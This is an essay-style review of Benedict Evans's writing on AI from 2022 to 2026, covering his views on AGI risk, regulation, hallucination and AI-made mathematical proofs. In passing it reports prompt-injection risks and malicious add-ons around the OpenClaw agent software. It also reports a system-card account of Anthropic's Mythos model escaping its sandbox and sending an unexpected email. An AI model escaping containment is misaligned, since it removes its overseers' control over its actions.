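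Evans returned to the subject on 28 June. By then the government had let about 100 US companies and agencies back in, and OpenAI's latest models faced the same restrictions. "One has to laugh at Anthropic and the 'safety' activists," he wrote, because they had asked for restrictions for years and then objected to the ones they got. He also teased the tech figures who had backed Trump to escape arbitrary regulation. But in the same paragraph he conceded that "serious people" took the cyber threat very seriously and that "doing something is reasonable". Further down, he mentioned the cyberattack that had stopped Jaguar Land Rover's production for five weeks. Investigators blamed Russia, and Evans asked what would happen when attackers no longer needed a country's support.

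The joke about the activists is unfair, because someone can want a law with clear tests and a right of appeal and still object when officials ban a product overnight. Evans raised this objection himself, complaining of "no process or transparency" in the same item and of "no due process or repeatability" a week later, when the government lifted the controls on Anthropic.

His doubts that the ban could work are more persuasive. Anthropic had accused Alibaba of using 29 million fake accounts to copy the capabilities of Anthropic's models, and Evans estimated that Chinese labs were at most a year behind. If he is right, export controls give developers months to fix vulnerable software. That extra time could still be useful, though Evans didn't consider this.

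### Catastrophic risk

Evans set out his view of catastrophic risk in an essay, "Ways to think about AGI" (May 2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system that can do whatever a person can do with their mind. He argued that nobody has a theory of general intelligence, or of why LLMs work so well, so experts are guessing whether they think AGI is near or far off. He compared some arguments for doom to St Anselm's proof of the existence of God, because defining AGI as something that will outthink people and escape any control assumes the danger the argument is meant to prove. He preferred to expect more software and automation, with the usual scandals.

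The comparison works as a reply to people who argue from definitions, but it doesn't help much against someone who says it would be wise to test these systems carefully because nobody knows how capable they will become. Evans still agreed in 2026 that nobody knows this.

The newsletter is ruder than the essay. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Evans wrote on 12 April 2026 that the "crazy fringes of the 'doomers'" were still around "even as everyone else concluded they're morons". It isn't clear whether "they" refers to the fringes or to everyone who worries about extinction. If he meant the larger group, he was wrong about the consensus. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, led by Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent researchers in the field, includes loss of control among the risks it assesses.

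Dario Amodei's essays get similar treatment. When Amodei published 20,000 words on the future of AI in January 2026, Evans joked in Benedict's Newsletter of 1 February that he had asked ChatGPT for a summary, and that apparently nobody should worry and all the guardrails should go. In June he gave another Amodei essay one sentence, saying it asked governments to stop labs from building things while Anthropic launched more of them. Anthropic has long answered this charge by arguing that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. People can reasonably find that argument self-serving, but Evans doesn't present it to his readers.

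### What gets in and what doesn't

The issue of 1 February came out within days of an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, and both cover OpenClaw, open-source software for running an AI agent on a personal computer. Evans made it his lead story and the subject of his column. He explained that people install it on a Mac and leave it running, and it uses the big companies' models and installs whatever tools it needs for a job. He traced its appeal to the old hobbyist computer clubs and to frustration with Siri. He was unimpressed by Moltbook, a forum where the agents post messages to one another, and compared the excitement to photocopying a note that reads "I'm alive" and marvelling at the photocopier.

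Mowshowitz, writing for people who already knew what OpenClaw was, spent only a few sentences on it. He thought it was important but early, because nobody had sorted out the security problems, and that dismissing it as hype was a mistake. A newcomer would learn far more from Evans about what the software does. Evans said only of the danger that such an assistant is "vastly harder to do safely/securely/reliably". The free edition breaks off there, so premium subscribers may have got more.

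The risk was already public. Two days before Evans's issue, Willison had warned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, and called OpenClaw his pick for the software "most likely to result in a Challenger disaster". Transformer's *Moltbook isn’t an AI zoo. It’s an unsecured AI biolab* reported that OpenClaw's marketplace contained hundreds of malicious add-ons and that Moltbook had exposed the keys to its users' agents.

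The two newsletters differ more in their coverage of the rest of the week's news. Mowshowitz covered Bengio's report, OpenAI's new head of preparedness and a former DeepSeek researcher's remark that the lab had little computing power left for safety work. Evans covered none of these, but he did include proposed British rules for Google's AI summaries and an analysis of China's register of AI models, which suggests he follows regulation more closely than safety research. Both reported that the United Arab Emirates had invested in the Trump family's crypto company before Trump let the country buy advanced chips.

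The same gap appears in a wider set of thirteen issues, the one of 27 July 2025 and twelve dated between 1 February and 5 July 2026. They contain no item on outside safety evaluations or on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They also don't discuss system cards, the documents in which labs publish test results for new models. Three of the thirteen are free editions without the full column. The closest item is a one-line link on 1 March to a US intelligence report about malware hidden in LLMs or their training data. In the 31 May issue, Evans wrote several paragraphs on Anthropic's funding and revenue but didn't discuss how its models behave.

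In April, Evans made Anthropic's Mythos his lead item one week and told readers a lot about what the model could do to other people's computers, but he did not mention that Anthropic had trouble containing it. Anthropic's system card described how Mythos had escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment for testing. A researcher eating a sandwich in a park found out from an unexpected email the model had sent, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*.

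Ben Werdmuller, a technologist and blogger, had noticed a similar gap in Evans's December 2023 presentation. In *AI, and everything else*, a short post on the slides, he was reassured that Evans had the same business questions as everyone else, but regretted that there was "no mention of the ethical issues".

On 8 March 2026, Evans wrote that AI companies' use of copyrighted work "isn't as simple as 'piracy'", but asked what it means to build a trillion-dollar industry on analysing what other people have made. In the same issue, he linked to a study of gender bias in LLMs and suggested that the bias could arise because people write less about things they all agree on, which leaves models less text to learn them from. He put the study under "Outside interests", along with items on the punk musician Richard Hell's tenement and a new treatment for sleeping sickness.

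## How has its view of AI changed since 2022?

Evans's opinions on AI have changed less than the technology has. By 2026 he had stopped asking whether progress was slowing, and he accepted that models had transformed programming. But he was still complaining about invented facts in their output, much as he had in ChatGPT's first month.

The oldest publicly available issue is No. 568, a free edition from 26 November 2024, so this section has to use Evans's essays and slides for 2022 and 2023.

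### From a side topic to the main subject

*ChatGPT and the Imagenet moment* (Evans, 2022) compared the excitement about ChatGPT, then two weeks old with 2m users, to an earlier leap in machine learning. Programmers had never managed to write rules that could distinguish a photo of a cat from one of a dog. Machine learning instead found the patterns in a million examples of each, and its success in Imagenet, an image-recognition contest, drew the whole industry's attention. Generative AI reversed the process by making new things that fitted a pattern.

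When Evans asked ChatGPT for his biography, the output falsely listed a job at Bain, a company he had founded and some books he had written. He thought it was a very accurate picture of what such biographies tend to contain. In his view, whether that counted as an error depended on the use, so he proposed sorting uses by how much error they could tolerate. A wrong hairstyle doesn't matter in a parody of *Alien*, but a 2% error can break a contract or a piece of JavaScript.

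AI was still a side topic two months later. *The New Gatekeepers* (Evans, 2023), his February slide presentation, covered generative AI under the last of its three headings, "Dreams for the future". By December, AI came first in the title of his next presentation, *AI, and everything else*, which opened with Bill Gates calling ChatGPT revolutionary. In mid-2024, Evans began an essay on virtual reality by saying it felt "a little odd" to write about anything but generative AI (ooh.directory, *Benedict Evans — Essays*).

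In *Unbundling AI*, Evans (2023) wrote that you could spend a week watching veteran AI scientists argue about whether AI models' errors could be fixed and learn only that they didn't know. He thought the same was true of arguments about AGI.

In November 2024 he began to doubt whether the models would keep improving. In Benedict's Newsletter No. 568 he wrote that they all seemed to be "converging on the same point", and asked whether pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, was slowing down. His slides that month listed obstacles, including the wait for chips and electricity and a possible shortage of training data. He was already uneasy about data-centre investment too, writing that "we have seen that movie before" when a banker complained of having too many deals to staff.

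The same issue has his firmest statement on AGI. He recalled that his 2023 slides had asked whether AI might be a path to it, and added "(no)". That is hard to reconcile with *Unbundling AI*, or with his May 2024 essay, in which he argued that experts could only guess. The "(no)" may have been a throwaway joke, but by June 2026 he was writing that nobody knew how much better the models could get.

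### 2026: better models, familiar mistakes

A year after No. 568, worry about a bubble had replaced worry about a slowdown. On 23 November 2025 Evans noted that Nvidia's shares had fallen even though its revenue had risen from $35bn to $57bn in a year. Two weeks later he called talk of data centres in space "a good sign of a bubble".

In February 2026, a post by the developer Matt Shumer went viral. Shumer argued that the latest models were in effect a second generation of AI, that everything had changed since the previous autumn and that change would now come much faster. On 15 February Evans told readers to read the post for its psychology and not to agree with it. In his column, "Bubbles and Scares", he remembered joining an investment bank in spring 1999, when people felt they should throw away their reservations because everything was going to happen "this afternoon", when in fact it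 took 20 years.

Evans accepted that the models were "a step change in what software engineers can do". He then described asking one to put a red box inside a green box, which it couldn't do, and getting made-up numbers in its answer to another question. He replied "Bullshit" to people who said hallucination (the invention of facts) was fixed. He also argued that passing the bar exam didn't make a model a lawyer, and that a model couldn't knock on doors and win the trust of frightened people, as a reporter does.

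This is a good answer to anyone who thought whole professions were about to disappear, but a weaker one to Shumer's claim about speed. METR later estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and it placed the change after October 2025, about when Shumer did. Evans's own view had shifted by 14 June, when he wrote that the curve "gets steeper every day". In the same issue he recommended an account of using Anthropic's Fable to make software without writing code, so that non-technical readers could see "just how far this tech has gone".

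Evans's view changed most on programming, which one would not have predicted from how he sorted uses of AI in 2022. He had grouped code with contracts, as things that a small error can ruin. But a programmer can run code to see whether it works, so a model can make many mistakes along the way and still produce something usable. A model's usefulness turned out to depend more on how easily someone can find its errors than on how much damage they would do.

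In "Jagged edges" (22 March 2026), Evans described looking up how many parcels the US postal service delivered, which took him five minutes by hand. ChatGPT first gave him the figure for the wrong kind of year, then an estimate, then a claim that the number wasn't in the press releases, and finally the number from the press releases. He also gave two chatbots a 1960 census report and asked how many people worked as librarians. Gemini found the number and pointed out that there were four, with different definitions. ChatGPT gave a number that wasn't in the document.

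These are single tries by one user, who doesn't say which versions he used, and one of the three succeeded. They show that the problem still existed in March 2026, but not how common it was. The column is better at explaining why users can't plan around the problem. A model may be good at one task and bad at a very similar one, and which tasks it does well changes with every release. Researchers' tests are just as uneven, and so are users' guesses about what will work. Google had blind spots too, but people could see when a search had failed, whereas LLMs "fail silently".

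Evans also returned to the example of his own biography, which he had used in 2022 to ask what counts as false. He now used it to ask who can check ChatGPT's answers, since the biography would contain mistakes that he could correct but a stranger couldn't spot.

### How much of the news is about AI?

A small count of three issues, one from each year, suggests that AI already dominated the News section by late 2024. The issues are dated 26 November 2024, 27 July 2025 and 28 June 2026. Each heading counts as one item, however many stories it covers. An item is "mainly about AI" if its subject is an AI product, company, researcher or policy, the use of AI in an industry, or the chips and data centres that run it. Apple's price rises in June 2026 therefore don't count, although Evans blamed them on AI's demand for memory.

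| Issue | News items | Mainly about AI | Mention AI at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2024 | 5 | 3 (60%) | 4 (80%) |
| 27 July 2025 | 8 | 5 (63%) | 7 (88%) |
| 28 June 2026 | 9 | 5 (56%) | 6 (67%) |

The share hardly changes, but three issues are a very small sample, and reclassifying one item would shift a figure by 11 to 20 percentage points. The counting rule also matters, because the first two issues have a catch-all item called "The week in AI", containing four and six stories. Counting those stories separately raises the main shares to 75% and 77%, which makes June 2026 look like a fall. Neither count shows any sign of a rise after 2024. If AI pushed other subjects out of the newsletter, it did so mostly before then, in the years with no open issues.

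### Like every platform shift, except one thing

The first half of Evans's main argument about AI is that it is another platform shift, like the PC, the web and the smartphone, and that nobody can tell at the start of a platform shift which products and companies will matter. His favourite example is from 2000, when clients kept asking him what the killer app was for 3G, the first mobile networks built for data. The answer was having the internet in your pocket, but that took a decade, and none of the companies he was studying benefited.

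New platforms also tend to be bad at what the old ones did. In "Are better models better?", an essay that Willison quotes, Evans argued that this matters little at first, because new platforms succeed by doing something else. Perhaps you can run a bank on PCs, for example, but only 20 years later. Evans expected AI to spread faster than earlier platforms, because users didn't have to buy a new device. Generative AI "is just a website", he told the magazine Contagious in *Benedict Evans: 'AI will just be software...unless it kills us all'*, an interview about AI in 2024.

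On 27 July 2025, in "Ten AI questions", Evans wrote that nobody knew how good generative AI would be in 12 or 24 months, and that this question "determines everything else". By contrast, he wrote, people in 1995 could predict the speed of computers and internet connections a year or two ahead, and in 2007 they could be sure that the iPhone wouldn't roll up or project images onto the retina. He then said "that aside" and moved on to web publishing, graduate jobs and shopping.

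Eleven months later, in "Radical uncertainty", he made the same comparison in more detail. He used the iPhone example again, and noted that there were only 100m PCs in the world in the mid-1990s and that phone companies couldn't give everyone fibre broadband within a year. But he now explained the exception by saying that nobody has a good theory of why LLMs work so well. He dropped the limit of 12 or 24 months, and admitted that the problem, which he had previously set aside, could overturn his own views on chatbots and commodity models. On 28 June he added that almost four years after ChatGPT, "we're no closer" to knowing.

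So the argument became better supported and more modest. Readers had already noticed it in Evans's autumn 2025 slides. The CFA UK member listed an "Unknown Ceiling" among the takeaways, and Dubach's *Is AI Really Eating the World?* likewise reported that the larger effects on products, industries and jobs remained uncertain.

The June column also compares AI to an S-curve, in which progress is slow, then steep, then flat. Evans doesn't use algebra, but it supports his caution. A standard S-curve is L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate and m is the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, this is almost exactly L × e^(k(t − m)), which is exponential growth. A ceiling ten times higher with a correspondingly later midpoint gives practically the same early curve, so someone with only the early data can measure the growth rate but not the ceiling.

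"Physical limits" is the wrong name for what Evans means, though. The physical limits on AI are among the things people know best, and his own slides listed chips and electricity in 2024. But nobody can predict which tasks a model will be able to do once it has them. He also overstates the contrast with the past. People could rule out some futures because they knew how many PCs existed, but by his own account this didn't stop anyone from asking the wrong question about 3G.

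### "Out of scope"

In "Out of scope", published on 28 June 2026, Evans suggested that some work might be unsuitable for AI by its nature, and gave what amount to three tests. It is hard to say what the models will never do if nobody knows how good they will get.

The first is whether you can explain the task. People often can't say how they do their jobs, and much of what they know isn't written down or mentioned on recorded calls. Expert systems, an older kind of AI, failed for this reason, because specialists had to spell out their rules. But Evans had explained in 2022 that machine learning succeeded because nobody had to spell out the rules for recognising a cat. A model needs examples instead, and companies can create them. In his March issue he reported that DoorDash was paying its drivers to film their tasks, probably to make training data. Models may therefore be able to learn unwritten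 knowledge once someone finds it worth recording.

Next, Evans asks whether checking the answer takes less work than doing the task yourself. You can easily look through 50 AI-made pictures of people using your product and make sure nobody has three legs. But if a machine enters a thousand data points and you know five are wrong, you have to check them all, and Evans says you have saved no time.

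That isn't always true. If two systems enter the same thousand points and each makes five independent errors, they will disagree on about ten points, and a person can check just those. The chance of both getting a given point wrong is 0.005 × 0.005, so the expected number of shared errors in the whole set is 0.025. Real systems often misread the same smudged figure, so the true number would be higher, but checking only the disagreements could still save a lot of work.

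Quick checks also help only if someone does them. In the Data section of the same issue, Evans linked to an analysis of medical research, which found that citations of non-existent papers had reached 57 per 100,000 papers in early 2026. Looking up a reference takes about a minute, but evidently neither the authors nor the reviewers had done it.

His last test is whether you want the average answer. Evans describes LLMs as systems that produce what a good answer would probably look like. A client may want that from a lawyer or an advertising agency as a starting point, but often pays for something nobody else would have said. He made the same point about music in 2022, arguing that a model could produce endless disco, and even punk if you described it well enough, but couldn't detect that people were ready for punk. In 2026 he was a little less sure, and said that breaking the rules might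 itself be a pattern models could learn.

### The tests and the autumn's mathematics

The open issues stop in July 2026, before AI produced a run of major mathematical proofs, so they don't include Evans's view of those proofs. Applying his tests to the proofs is therefore an inference rather than his own argument.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The proof established that the work needed to multiply two very large n-by-n grids grows as n to the power 9/4, and that no method can do better. Decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2, as Andreas Maier (2026) explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. OpenAI also released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous open problem in optimisation,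 that day, as Sophie Huiberts (2026) described in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The disproof passed a check by Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by strict rules.

Mathematics passes the first test easily, because a problem of this kind comes with exact definitions. It also suits the second better than almost any other work, because Lean's result doesn't depend on how plausible a proof looks or how many attempts failed before it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, and a proof checker can't detect some faults. In Douglas, Gross and colleagues' *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), for example, five outside experts accepted OpenAI's computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined, but complained that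 it didn't properly credit the earlier human work it relied on.

The third test is a problem for Evans's account. If asked for the exponent, a system that gave the answer most experts considered likely would have answered 2. His claim that these systems "score 'good' as 'matches the training data'" leaves out a large part of how labs now train them. In reinforcement learning, a model gets a reward when its answer passes a check, such as whether code runs correctly, and the answer doesn't have to resemble anything people have written.

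Evans had described the principle in his December 2022 essay, which is a better guide to the autumn's results than the 2026 column. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, could play against itself and test which moves worked, so it found moves that experts considered original. A million monkeys might type a play better than Shakespeare's, but nobody could find it among the gibberish. He concluded that originality needs "automated, scalable feedback", which Lean provides for proofs.

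The column holds up better where no such feedback exists. An agency has nothing like Lean to check whether a strange slogan will work. In 2022 Evans also asked whether machines could come up with the questions as well as the answers. Solving famous open problems doesn't settle that, because people chose those problems and spent years establishing that they were important.

Evans's next presentation came out in the same month as the matrix proof. He called it "AI Questions", after titling the previous four "AI eats the world". The new title is only slight evidence that his view had changed, because he was already in the habit of framing his views as questions. In his May 2026 slides, he introduced his thesis about chatbots, labs and apps by warning that these might be the wrong answers, "but hopefully they're the right questions".
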